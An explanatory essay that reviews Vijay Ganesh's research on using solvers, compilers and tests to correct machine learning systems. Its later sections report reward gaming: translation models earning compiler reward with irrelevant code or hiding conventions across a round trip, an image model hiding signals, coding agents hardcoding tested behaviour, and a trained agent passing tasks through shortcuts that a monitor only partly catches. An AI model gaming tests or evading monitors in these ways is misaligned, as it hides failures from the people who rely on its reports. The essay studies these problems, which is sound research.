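# Vijay Ganesh's program of logic-guided machine learning

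## Ganesh's argument for correcting learners with logical reasoners

Vijay Ganesh is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who builds solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical or mathematical constraints has a solution and give one if it does. According to his CV, his solver STP has helped find thousands of bugs in software such as Debian Linux, and his solver MapleSAT won two gold medals at the field's annual competition in 2016. He argues that solvers and similar tools should correct machine learning systems, so that what the systems learn agrees with known facts and with precise statements of what they must do. His group has used this idea in systems that recover equations from data (LGML and LGGA), train neural networks (GDSolver), translate code (CoTran) and adapt language models (RLSF).

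### Examples, specifications and counterexamples

A machine learning system adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match a set of examples, but many functions match the same examples. Suppose a learner sees only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The functions y = x, y = x² and y = x³ all pass through both. More examples would narrow the choice, as would a fact known in advance, such as that the function gives the same output for x and −x. Ganesh's group calls such a fact an auxiliary truth. It serves as a partial specification, which states precisely some of what a program or learned model must do.

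A solver can check this symmetry directly. The user asks for a value of x at which x³ and (−x)³ differ, and the solver returns one, such as x = 1, where the outputs are 1 and −1. That value is a counterexample, an input on which a candidate breaks its specification. For x², the solver reports that no such value exists, which settles the question for every input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried.

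The word "reasoner" covers SAT, SMT and MILP solvers, theorem provers, compilers and computer algebra systems, all of which check formal objects by rules. SAT solvers handle formulas whose variables are true or false. SMT solvers also handle numbers and other data types. MILP solvers optimize a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

### The pattern inside a SAT solver

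Ganesh's argument generalizes from the way solvers correct themselves. Take the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or z).

A SAT solver starts by trying a value, say x = false. The first clause now holds only if y is true, and the second only if y is false, so the solver has reached a conflict. It then works out that, whatever value y has, one of those two clauses fails unless x is true. The solver adds this result as a new clause, "x", goes back, and sets x to true. The last clause now requires z to be true, y can have either value, and the formula has a solution.

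The added clause rules out more than the one failed attempt. Three variables allow eight assignments, and the clause "x" rules out the four in which x is false. In a large formula, a single learnt clause can rule out exponentially many assignments. Most modern SAT solvers use this method, called conflict-driven clause learning.

Ganesh, Seshia and Jha (2023), in *Machine learning and logic*, find the same cycle in program verification. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, checks a simplified model of a system. The model allows everything the system can do and more, so if the model is free of errors, the system is too. When the check finds an error, a solver tests whether the original system could produce it. If not, the simplification caused a false alarm, so the method restores enough detail to rule it out and checks again. In a related method for constructing programs,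 a learner proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier searches for an input on which the program breaks its specification. Any such input becomes another example for the next attempt.

### The 2023 paper

The three authors have worked on these methods themselves. Somesh Jha, of the University of Wisconsin, co-invented CEGAR, and Sanjit Seshia, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote an early paper on the program-constructing variant. Their article, published online in June 2023, is a perspective paper, meaning that it argues for a way of seeing a field.

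Ganesh and colleagues see a loop between two processes. An "abstractor" proposes an approximation, such as a partial assignment, a simplified program or a learned model. A "refiner" checks the proposal and sends back a correction, and the two repeat until the approximation is good enough for the purpose. In the formula above, the abstractor is the part of the solver that tried x = false, and the refiner is the part that derived the clause "x". They liken the pair to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and an environment returns rewards. They identify three trends that fit this description: machine learning that helps solvers choose and order their steps, combinations of learning and deduction that construct or verify programs, and solvers that give feedback to machine learning models.

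Using learning to help solvers is the most mature of these, and much of Ganesh's reputation comes from it. MapleSAT uses a learning method to decide which variable to try next. It favours variables that recently took part in conflicts from which the solver derived new clauses, because they are likely to do so again soon. Georgia Tech's *Award-winning Software Tool Uses Innovative Approach* (2024) describes a later example, the SMT solver Z3-alpha, which uses machine learning to build its solving strategies and won several categories of that year's SMT competition. In both solvers, a bad choice by the learned component wastes time but cannot make the answer wrong, since every deduction still follows logical rules. Neural networks that directly predict whether a formula has a solution lack that protection, and Ganesh and colleagues judge them poor in scalability, accuracy and generalization.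 The protection is also missing when the learned model is itself the product, which is the situation Ganesh's logic-guided program addresses.

### Solvers as a source of feedback for neural networks

A neural network learns through gradients, numbers that indicate how a small change in each of its internal weights would change its error. An ordinary solver provides none, because its answer jumps from one solution to another as its input changes. Ganesh and colleagues describe two ways around this. SATNet, by Po-Wei Wang and colleagues, replaces the exact solver with a smooth approximation through which gradients can pass. It learned to complete Sudoku puzzles presented as images from examples, without being given the rules. Marin Vlastelica and colleagues kept an exact solver and computed a substitute gradient around it. In one of their tasks, a network reads a picture of a map and a solver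 finds the shortest route. The training data contain only the correct routes, so the network has to learn what information about the terrain to give the solver. Ganesh and colleagues prefer the second approach. They write that smooth solvers are slower and offer weaker guarantees, and that a network that requires one cannot benefit from decades of progress on exact solvers.

LGML and LGGA place the solver outside the learner. Programs that derive equations from data often overfit, producing equations that match the examples and little else. An SMT solver therefore compares each proposed equation with known facts about the subject and returns a counterexample when the two disagree. The paper briefly raises, as a natural question, whether solvers and provers could improve language models' reasoning, and it cites early work that joins such models to proof assistants.

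The solvers in these systems do rather different jobs, which the phrase "corrective feedback" obscures. SATNet learns its rules from the training data, so its solver has no independent standard for detecting a wrong rule. The route-finding solver returns the best path for whatever costs the network supplies, even if they are wrong. Only LGML and LGGA use the solver to compare the learner's output with a specification that people wrote beforehand, and the rest of Ganesh's program builds on this arrangement.

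The paper claims only that solver feedback can help improve models' "accuracy, generalizability, and robustness with respect to partial specifications or domain knowledge". In ordinary usage, accuracy means correct answers on the task, generalizability means correct answers on inputs unlike the training examples, and robustness means that small disturbances do not change the answers for the worse. One research question in the paper is how reasoning can improve the accuracy, generalizability and trustworthiness of learning. Neither list includes data efficiency, which is how few training examples a method needs to reach a given result. Claims about data efficiency come from individual systems, including LGML.

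Ganesh and colleagues say in a footnote that they offer no experiments in support, and they describe the feedback loop only informally. Their case therefore rests on an analogy with SAT solvers, but the analogy is weak in one respect. A learnt clause constrains a solver for the rest of its search, so the solver cannot repeat the mistake. A neural network that receives a counterexample as one more training example only shifts its weights a little. It may still get that input wrong, and the shift may make previously correct answers wrong. Experiments would be needed to show whether the loop works as well for learners as it does for solvers.

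### Training, verification and checking in use

Ganesh and Jha had raised the same question a year earlier. In July 2022 they and Sébastien Bardin, of the French research institute CEA LIST, ran a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany. In their report, *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, they call neural networks brittle and unreliable and ask whether a CEGAR-style loop with a solver could help train networks to withstand adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause errors. They left the question open. Ganesh spoke about learned choices inside SAT solvers, and his student Joseph Scott presented LGML. Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University described a network layer that calls an SMT solver during both training and use. He reported that models with such a layer can outperform conventional ones, especially when training data are scarce.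 Ganesh and Jha later co-authored *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* with him, which ML Anthology lists as a 2023 NeurIPS conference paper.

Ganesh's talks have since moved towards language models. In 2022 he lectured on logic-guided learning as a route to automated scientific discovery, and by November 2024 he was giving a talk titled "From Solvers to LLMs". Georgia Tech's *Vijay Ganesh Seminar* (2025) gives the broadest version of the idea in its abstract. The machine learning model is a synthesizer that generates equations, code, proofs or molecules, and the reasoner is a verifier that returns corrections during training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) or inference (use of the finished model).

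What a reasoner can guarantee depends on when it acts. Feedback during training may make violations rarer, but even feedback from a perfectly reliable solver does not prove that the trained model meets the specification on new inputs, so a training result is weak evidence of correctness. Verifying the finished model can provide that proof. A solver searches for an input on which the model violates a given property, and if none exists, the property holds for every input it covers. A reasoner can also check each output as the model produces it. Any output that passes meets the specification, even if the model is unreliable, but checking does not improve the model, and the user needs a plan for outputs that fail.

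### Slow solvers and missing specifications

All of these checks need a solver that finishes in reasonable time, and solvers sometimes do not. SAT is NP-complete. No one knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe that none exists. Ganesh and colleagues accept that, for most classes of formulas, no solver will scale well beyond a certain size.

Ganesh has spent much of his career arguing that the worst case is a poor guide to how solvers perform in practice. In his curriculum vitae, he points out that they routinely handle formulas from real applications with tens of millions of variables and clauses. He and his collaborators attribute this to the structure of such formulas, in which variables fall into clusters within clusters and clauses overlap in ways that keep proofs short. Ganesh reports that proof size grows only polynomially with formula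 size when formulas have the structure typical of industrial problems, but he describes the theory behind this finding as work in progress.

The reply is strongest for software and hardware problems, for which solvers were first developed. Neural networks are harder to analyse. Bardin and colleagues noted in 2022 that Reluplex and its successors, then among the best solvers for the purpose, could handle at most a few thousand nodes, while networks in practical use had millions. The objection about computation is therefore strongest for verifying finished networks. An equation or a short program is much smaller for the reasoner to examine, and LGML, CoTran and RLSF all examine the learner's output, not its internal weights.

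Missing specifications are the harder problem. At Dagstuhl, Chih-Hong Cheng of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS drew on his experience with safety-critical systems to argue that the real challenge in formally verifying self-driving cars is specifying the conditions under which the car has to operate. His workaround is to learn a description of those conditions from the training data. The proof then holds only for inputs that fit the description, and a monitor in the car flags those that do not. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in program construction, where counterexample-guided methods fall short if good specifications are unavailable, verification is resource-intensive or the counterexamples give the learner little information.

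Their answer is to rely on partial specifications and domain knowledge. This makes the method usable on many more problems, since people often know something exact about a function they cannot fully describe. It doesn't help with goals that nobody can state formally even in part, such as making an essay persuasive. Even where it does apply, the learner can still be wrong. In the earlier example, symmetry rules out y = x and y = x³, but y = x², y = x⁴ and y = |x| are all symmetric and all pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). A learner that settles on the wrong one will pass every check the solver can make, and only more examples or facts can expose the mistake.

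## Three experiments on learning from less data

Between 2020 and 2022, Ganesh's group built three systems to test whether a reasoner can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. LGML and LGGA use auxiliary truths, while GDSolver uses a solver that works directly on a network's weights, without outside facts. All three are early work on small problems. LGML and the short version of LGGA appeared as two-page student abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference.

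### LGML and the sine function

*LGML* (Scott, Panju and Ganesh, 2020) describes a loop that starts from a few labelled points and one auxiliary truth. A regression method finds a function, which must fit all the points almost perfectly. An SMT solver then searches for the input at which the function most violates the auxiliary truth. An oracle, which can give the correct output for any input, labels that input. The new point is added to the training data, and the regression method runs again. The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation remains.

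In the main test the unknown function is sine, and the auxiliary truth is sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1. Since cosine is the derivative of sine, the truth becomes a condition on the candidate alone: f(x)² + f′(x)² = 1. A fitted function will rarely satisfy this exactly, so the solver looks for an x that makes the following query true:

|f(x)² + f′(x)² − 1| > ε

Here ε is the error that the query tolerates. A single query may not find the worst violation, so LGML searches for it with a series of queries, using bisection. Suppose the solver finds a violation greater than 0.1. LGML doubles ε to 0.2 and the solver finds one again, but at 0.4 it finds none. The worst violation must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so the next query uses 0.3, and each answer halves the remaining interval. The violation at the last x the solver returned is within the final interval's width of the worst. The series begins at the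 smallest error LGML aims for, and if the solver finds no violation there, that result is the proof that ends the loop. The solver treats the function in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three significant digits, so a proof would cover a rounded version of the function.

The learner was a neural network with two hidden layers of three nodes each. After 30 rounds it had 32 training points. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical gap between predicted and true values, was 0.037 on 10,000 test points. The function's values range from −1 to 1. A network trained on 100,000 points without LGML had a larger error. Scott and colleagues call this an improvement in data efficiency of "several orders of magnitude". *AI for scientific discovery*, a page from a seminar on machine learning and logic, later described it as "many orders of magnitude".

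The comparison does not support such a large claim. On a curve with one input, 100,000 points leave almost no gaps, so a network that still misses the curve has a problem other than a lack of data. It may be too small, or its optimizer may have stopped too early. Scott and colleagues describe the baseline only as an "out-of-the-box" network. LGML's network came close to sine with only a few nodes, so if the baseline was the same size, the problem would have to be the optimizer.

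The auxiliary truth is also unusually strong. Differentiating f² + f′² = 1 gives 2f′(f + f″) = 0, and the only smooth functions that satisfy the original condition are the constants 1 and −1 and the waves sin(x + c), where c is any horizontal shift. These waves include cosine. The truth therefore leaves only sine's horizontal position to be found, and two or three well-placed points could in principle determine it. A scientist looking for an unknown law would rarely know this much about it beforehand.

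LGML cannot use this knowledge directly, however. The network trains only on labelled points, and the truth affects only which points are chosen, so the data must distinguish sine from the other waves. LGML's value therefore depends on whether the solver chooses better points than a simpler rule would. Thirty-two evenly spaced points already trace a few periods of a sine wave quite well, but Scott and colleagues do not compare LGML with any other way of choosing points. For sine, they report only the error at round 30, not that the loop ever ended in a proof. They also tested LGML on the Pythagorean theorem but give no figures.

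*Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (Medina, Gangan and colleagues, 2023) compares a different selection rule with random selection, the kind of comparison that LGML lacks. The method keeps several candidate equations and asks for the label of the point where their predictions differ most. For a bell-curve formula, starting from three points, it recovered the equation more often than random selection did with the same amount of data. Choosing points carefully can therefore save data, but this rule needs neither a solver nor an auxiliary truth, so LGML would have to outperform it to show that the solver adds something.

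The need for an oracle also limits the method. Any calculator can serve as the oracle for sine, but an unknown physical law would require a new experiment at exactly the setting the solver picks, which may be expensive or impossible.

Using a solver to enlarge the training set was not new either. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) describes a 2019 method by Bladek and Krawiec that used SMT solvers to check candidate equations for properties such as symmetry and added counterexamples to the data. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) argues against that approach because solver queries take a lot of computation and solvers do not fully support functions such as sine. It checks candidates at sample points instead, and Ganesh's group used a similar approach in its next system.

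### LGGA and free data points

*Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms* (LGGA, 2020) still uses auxiliary truths, but not the solver or the oracle. LGGA is a method for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of formulas, discards poor ones, and produces new ones by altering and combining the rest. LGGA uses auxiliary truths in scoring the formulas and as a source of extra data.

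Two resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Someone who does not know this formula may still know that the combined resistance is zero if either resistor has zero resistance. For resistances of 0 and 800 ohms, the wrong formula r₁ + r₂ gives 800 instead of 0, so the violation is 800. LGGA finds the largest violation of each such truth across the dataset, averages these values, and adds the weighted average to the usual mean squared error. The added term can penalize a wrong formula even when the formula fits every data point.

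The extra data come from known truths such as symmetry. Swapping the two resistors does not change their combined resistance, so if resistors of 2 and 3 ohms combine to 1.2 ohms, resistors of 3 and 2 ohms do too. In each generation, LGGA checks the best formula against the truths and can add points of this kind where it finds a violation. No oracle has to label the new points, because the truth and the existing data determine their outputs, so they contain no information beyond the truth and the original measurements. They are useful because most symbolic regression programs accept only data, and the points express the truth in that form.

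In *Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms (Student Abstract)*, Ashok, Scott and colleagues tested LGGA by passing its enlarged datasets to two established programs, Eureqa and TuringBot. For each equation, they started with many random points and removed some until the program could no longer find the formula within 15 minutes. They repeated this with LGGA's dataset, and ran the whole experiment five times.

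Eureqa needed about 21 ordinary data points to find the resistor formula, but about 8 from LGGA's dataset. That saving of (21 − 8)/21, or 61.9%, is the paper's "up to a 61.9% improvement in data efficiency". It is close to the best result, but Eureqa also saved at least 43% on the other equations it could solve with either dataset. The claim of "up to 30.0%" means that a program found up to 30% more equations with LGGA's data than without it. In the published table of selected results, Eureqa solves 9 of 12 equations without LGGA and all 12 with it, while TuringBot goes from 10 to 12.

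TuringBot's results show how much these numbers depend on the program. It needed one point for the resistor formula, two for Coulomb's law and four for the gas law, with or without LGGA. With so little data, TuringBot must also have relied on its own preferences among formulas to find the right ones. The figure of 8 for Eureqa counts points from the enlarged dataset, some of which LGGA may have derived from others, so it is not the number of measurements a scientist would have to make.

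LGGA proves nothing about the formulas it finds, because it evaluates the truths only at points in the dataset.

### Other tests of prior knowledge

LGGA's lead author, Dhananjay Ashok, released its code, but the groups below tested the same general idea with their own methods and got more mixed results.

Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, describe their approach as similar to LGGA. They looked for equations that relate gas pressure to the amount of gas that sticks to a surface. During the search, a computer algebra system checked formulas against known facts, such as that no gas sticks at zero pressure. When Fox and colleagues rejected every formula that broke a fact, the search stalled, because it often has to go through bad formulas to reach a good one. Penalizing those formulas instead worked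 better. On nitrogen data, the genetic program PySR found the accepted equation only with the penalty. Without the penalty, only 2.2% of the formulas it generated satisfied the zero-pressure condition. The checks made the search require about ten times as much computation, and facts that poorly matched the data or the expected equations hindered it.

A correct constraint can make a formula harder to rediscover. Medina and colleagues tested four correct constraints on Newton's law of gravity, with ten data points in each run. One raised the rediscovery rate by about 10%, and the other three lowered it. They suggest that a constraint can favour wrong formulas that also satisfy it. For a formula giving the distance between two points, a symmetry constraint cut the data needed from 213 points to 139. The p-value was 0.061, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 6%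 of the time if the constraint had no effect.

In *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023) tried to learn the resistor formula from ten noisy measurements. Their learner is a neural network whose units are mathematical operations, so the trained network can be read as an equation. The prior knowledge included symmetry and the fact that two equal resistors have half the resistance of one. Adding it reduced the median error from 1.85 to 0.93, and from 2.73 to 0.08 when the network contained only the operations that the correct formula needs. LGGA's experiments count recovering the exact formula as success. The main version of this method never did so on this problem, and a variant did so in only 3 of 50 runs. Most runs produced a close approximation with extra terms.

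Constraints can also reduce accuracy. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) reports that in earlier experiments with constraints on properties such as whether a function rises or falls, every algorithm tested found formulas that obeyed the constraints, but the fit was slightly worse.

### GDSolver and the last layer of a network

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes a network's weights in small steps. It can stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the error even though better weights exist further away. GDSolver, which Ashok, Nagisetty and colleagues presented in *A Solver + Gradient Descent Training Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), uses a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver to look for those better weights.

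GDSolver runs gradient descent until the error on a separate validation set stops falling. It then holds the earlier layers fixed and gives the last layer to an MILP solver, which searches near the current weights for values that do better on the training data. Gradient descent continues from the solver's weights, and the two alternate. Changing only the last layer keeps the solver's problem linear, because the inputs to that layer are known numbers and only the weights that multiply them are unknown. If two layers could change at once, unknown weights would multiply each other, which the solver cannot handle.

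In tasks that predict a number, the solver must find weights that reduce the error on every training point it receives. In classification, it maximizes the number of correct answers on a batch of 32 examples that the network currently gets wrong. Limiting the search to nearby weights makes it faster and reduces the risk of overfitting.

Ashok and colleagues first tested GDSolver on four small regression tasks, such as learning to return the input unchanged. Ten passes through the data plus one use of the solver gave, on average, 31.5% lower error in 48% less time than 20 passes of the best gradient-descent baseline. The reduction in error ranged from about 55% on the simplest task to 11% on another. Ashok and colleagues had deliberately chosen functions that the baselines could learn well, so the result shows faster progress early in training but is weak evidence that the solver moved networks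 out of local minima where gradient descent would have stayed.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, GDSolver matched the baselines' accuracy (96% on MNIST) with half the training data. Its advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. Ashok and colleagues allowed GDSolver no more passes of gradient descent than the baselines, but the solver required additional computation. Of the three systems, GDSolver provides the most conventional evidence of data efficiency, because both it and the baselines learned from ordinary labelled examples, without an oracle or an auxiliary truth.

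It is also the furthest from Ganesh's argument about correctness, because the solver improves the fit to the training data but doesn't enforce any logical specification. In future work, Ashok and colleagues hope to train networks that obey such specifications, at least with high probability.

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, reached a stronger version of that goal by extending their earlier method for simpler models. Gradient descent trains the earlier layers, as in GDSolver, but an SMT solver sets the last layer so that a constraint holds for every input within stated bounds. One task was to predict a household's expenses under constraints such as keeping the total below the household's income. A network trained with a penalty for violations met the constraints in 93.5% of cases. A verification tool could still construct a violation close to about 97% of the data points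 for that network, but it found none for DeepSaDe.

With the guarantee, training on that task took about 28 hours, compared with less than four minutes for the network with the penalty, and the predictions were slightly worse. Across five tasks, DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long as the alternatives. When reading four handwritten digits whose sum had to exceed 10, it got all four right in 7% of cases, compared with 24% for an unconstrained network. Goyal and colleagues did not measure whether the constraints reduced the number of examples the network needed.

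## CoTran: training a code translator with compiler and test feedback

CoTran applies the corrective feedback loop to a language model that translates whole programs between Java and Python. Jana, Kishore and colleagues (2023) first described it in *Attention, Compilation, and Solver-based Symbolic Analysis are All You Need*. Jana, Jha and colleagues presented a heavily revised version, *CoTran*, in 2024 at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence. LGML and LGGA used only one or two facts about the function they were meant to find. In translation, the original program provides a complete specification because it determines the right output for every input, but checking a translation against that specification is difficult.

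### Why matching the reference is not enough

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a keyword, a symbol or a piece of a word. Ordinary training gives the model a Java program and a reference translation in Python, and raises the probability of each token in the reference. Every token counts about equally, although a single wrong one can break a program. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3 in Java, because dividing two whole numbers drops the remainder, but 3.5 in Python. A translation that copies the slash can therefore match the reference almost perfectly and still compute wrong results. A correct translation may also match little of the reference because it uses different variable names or another kind of loop.

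CoTran's results show that whether a translation works is only loosely connected to how closely its text matches the reference translation. CoTran started from CodeT5, an open model with about 220 million parameters. The final system raised the share of working Python-to-Java translations from CodeT5's 33.79% to 48.68%, but BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap with the reference, rose only from 60.16 to 61.19. The final system reproduced the reference exactly in 1.60% of cases.

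### The compiler reward

A compiler checks whether a program obeys the rules of its language and reports where it breaks them. For Python, which normally runs without a separate compilation step, CoTran uses the code checker pylint instead. An output that compiles scores 2. Any other output scores the position of its first error divided by its length plus one, so an error near the end costs less than one near the beginning. CoTran then multiplies the score by a penalty for departing from the reference length. For an output of n tokens and a reference of m tokens:

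reward = score × exp(−½ × ((n − m) / (m/4))²)

If the reference has 100 tokens, an output of 100 tokens with its first error at token 80 has the right length and keeps its full score of 80/101, or about 0.79. A 20-token program that only prints "Hello, world" compiles and scores 2, but it is 80 tokens too short. The penalty multiplies its score by exp(−5.12), about 0.006, which leaves a reward of about 0.012. Without the penalty, this program would earn more than twice as much as the 100-token translation.

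Jana and colleagues added the penalty to prevent this kind of reward gaming, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. It works against dummy programs of the wrong length, but an irrelevant program of 100 tokens that compiles still earns the full reward of 2. Models can produce such code even without being rewarded for it. CodeBERT, an older model trained on the same data without a compiler reward, wrote Java that compiled in 96.79% of cases but worked in only 0.74%.

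The compiler's score, like a solver's answer, provides no gradient. The 2023 version nevertheless added the feedback to the quantity that ordinary training minimizes. In an appendix to the later version, Jana and colleagues explain that feedback added in this way plays no role in the optimization, and they report that it brought little improvement. The ECAI version instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model samples translations and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Each translation receives one score, whereas the group's later system, RLSF, rewards individual tokens.

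### Tests from symbolic execution

The second reward measures what the program does. CoTran generates tests with Symflower, a commercial tool that uses symbolic execution. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs and records the conditions for taking each path. A solver then finds actual inputs that meet those conditions.

Symflower (2021), the company behind the tool, illustrates the method with a small function of two whole numbers, a and b. The function sets x to 1 and y to 0. If a is not 0, it changes y to x + 3, which is 4, and if b is also 0, it changes x to 2(a + b). It returns (a + b) / (x − y). There are three paths: a is 0, neither is 0, or only b is 0. On the last path, x is 2a and y is 4, so the function divides by zero when 2a = 4. Given these conditions, a solver returns a = 2 and b = 0, a pair that random testing could easily miss.

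For each Java program, the tool produces test inputs and the expected outputs. It succeeded on 5,738 of the training programs, with an average of 6.34 tests each. The test reward is essentially the share of tests that pass, so its maximum is 1. CoTran adds it to the compiler reward, so a model can get two thirds of the maximum combined reward by writing code that compiles and has the right length, even if every test fails.

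### The round trip through Python

The generated tests call Java functions, so they cannot run directly on a Python translation. CoTran therefore trains two models together. One translates the Java program into Python, the other translates that Python back into Java, and the tests run on the resulting Java. Both models receive the test reward, and each also receives a compiler reward for its own output.

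Errors in the two translations can cancel out. If the first model copies Java's division sign into the Python, 7 / 2 gives 3.5 instead of 3. If the second model then copies the sign back, the returned Java gives 3 again and passes every test, so training rewards both models for a faulty Python program. Because the models learn together, they could even develop their own convention, such as writing a minus for every plus in the Python and reversing it when translating back to Java.

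Something similar happened with a system that learned to convert images from one style to another and back, described in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). The system hid information about the original in the converted image as a nearly imperceptible signal, and used that signal for the reconstruction. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, who proposed evaluating code models with round trips in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024), warn that models trained to succeed at round trips may learn to pass the input through unchanged.

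CoTran's compiler reward discourages copying, because a Java program is not valid Python. The reward cannot detect the wrong division sign or the swapped plus and minus, because both still produce valid Python. The reference translations offer better protection, because CoTran alternates reinforcement learning with ordinary training, which pulls the intermediate Python towards code that people wrote. A penalty also keeps both models close to their starting versions.

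A newer system, *SEDCoT* (2026), avoids the round trip. It translates COBOL, an old business language, into C. A rule-based compiler first turns the COBOL into equivalent, though unreadable, C code, and symbolic execution generates tests from that code. The tests run directly on the language model's translation. *SEDCoT* also uses tests written by a language model, because symbolic execution works poorly on some programs.

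### Results and where the gains came from

Jana and colleagues built a dataset of over 57,000 Java-Python pairs, mostly from programming contest sites, and compared CoTran with 14 other tools. Three of these follow hand-written translation rules, and the rest are language models. The final test used 1,746 programs for problems that did not occur in training. A translation counted as functionally equivalent if it gave the right outputs on human-written tests that CoTran had not used in training. These tests ran on the translation itself, so errors that cancelled each other out could not inflate the result.

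When translating from Python to Java, 48.68% of CoTran's translations were functionally equivalent to the source and 76.98% compiled. The nearest competitor, PLBART, reached 38.26% and 75.77%, so CoTran's advantage was almost entirely in functional equivalence. The table shows the effects of CoTran's components separately.

| Python-to-Java version | Functionally equivalent | Compiles |
|---|---|---|
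| CodeT5, ordinary training | 33.79% | 68.84% |
| With CoTran's tokenizer | 40.41% | 73.63% |
| Plus compiler reward, reinforcement learning only | 42.78% | 74.80% |
| Plus compiler reward, alternating with ordinary training | 45.93% | 75.77% |
| Plus both rewards, reinforcement learning only | 43.92% | 75.14% |
| Plus both rewards, alternating with ordinary training | 48.68% | 76.98% |

The tokenizer, which keeps keywords and operators such as "elif" and ">=" whole, accounts for 6.62 of the 14.89 points gained over CodeT5 and involves no reasoner. The other 8.27 points came with the feedback, but only 3.51 of them came with reinforcement learning alone. The rest came from alternating it with ordinary training. No version received that extra ordinary training without the rewards, so some of the gain may not be due to feedback.

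The results in the other direction, from Java to Python, strengthen this doubt. The compiler reward with alternating training raised the share of programs that compile by only 0.67 points, from 96.12% to 96.79%, yet functional equivalence rose by 5.31 points. Programs that newly compiled can explain only a small part of that gain. Jana and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of correctness improve together, but the additional training could also explain the rest of the gain.

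They also argue that a graded compiler reward works much better than the yes-or-no verdict PPOCoder uses, because CoTran beat PPOCoder by 11.57 points when translating Python to Java. But PPOCoder also lacks CoTran's tokenizer and test reward, so it is fairer to compare each system with its own starting point. PPOCoder's functional equivalence is 3.32 points above CodeT5's, while the compiler reward under reinforcement learning alone raised CoTran's by 2.37 points. The graded reward does look better for compilation, which rose slightly in CoTran and is about nine points lower in PPOCoder than in CodeT5.

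A March 2023 version of ChatGPT did far better than CoTran at translating Java to Python, with 76.06% functional equivalence against 53.89%. From Python to Java, it reached only 21.65%. Jana, in *NeuroSymbolic LLM for Mathematical Reasoning and Software Engineering* (2024), presents this second result as evidence that feedback lets a small model surpass a much larger one. But ordinary training on the dataset, which ChatGPT did not receive, had already brought CodeT5 to 33.79% without feedback. ChatGPT's main difficulty was writing Java that compiled. About a quarter of its translations did, and most of those worked.

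### What passing tests establishes

A failed test proves that two programs differ, but Jana and colleagues acknowledge that passing tests cannot guarantee equivalence. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

A wrong translation from Java to Python can pass its tests. For example, Java's integer division and Python's // operator both give 3 for 7 divided by 2, but for −7 divided by 2, Java gives −3 and Python gives −4, because Python rounds down. A translation that uses // therefore passes any test in which both numbers are positive. Symbolic execution may also miss the error, since both pairs of inputs can follow the same path and that path may get only one test. Some of the translations in CoTran's 48.68% may contain such errors.

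Tests can also leave out part of what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked coding agents, language models that write and run code on their own, to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library in another. The 222 tests correctly checked the behaviour of a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library, but not whether the library produced that behaviour. Of the 12 runs in which agents could consult the tests, 11 passed at least 221. But in 7 of the 12, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing.

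Rewarding a model for passing tests can make such gaps worse. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding agent on software repair tasks with test results as the reward. On three benchmarks, the agent passed an average of 28.57% of tasks using shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Late in training, the share of tasks it passed without shortcuts fell sharply, although its overall pass rate could stay high. When the team added a monitor that penalized shortcuts, passes with shortcuts fell to 0.56% of tasks, and passes without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to classify the passes, so any that relied on undetected shortcuts would be counted as passes without shortcuts.

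Weak tests do not always do such damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on the same programming tasks with either about 3 tests per task or about 105. Nearly half of the programs that were rewarded for passing the small set but failed the large one contained real bugs. Even so, after 400 training steps the main model scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks when trained with the small set, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang found signs that training had favoured mistakes the models already made, without teaching them new ways to exploit the tests. CoTran's situation is closer to this one because its models are small and can only write code, whereas the Qwen agent could also search for solutions and edit surrounding files.

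## RLSF: turning a reasoner's error report into rewards for a language model

CoTran gives each translation a single score, so one wrong line lowers the reward for all the others. RLSF (reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback) scores each token separately, using the reasoner's report of where the errors are. Symbolic feedback is a training signal that comes from a reasoner rather than from human ratings or a learned reward model. Piyush Jha, Prithwish Jana, Ganesh and two others at Georgia Tech first posted the method in *RLSF: Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Feedback* (2024) and presented it at ECAI as *RLSF: Fine-tuning LLMs via Symbolic Feedback* (2025). They tried it on code, three chemistry tasks and an arithmetic puzzle.

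### The case against human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

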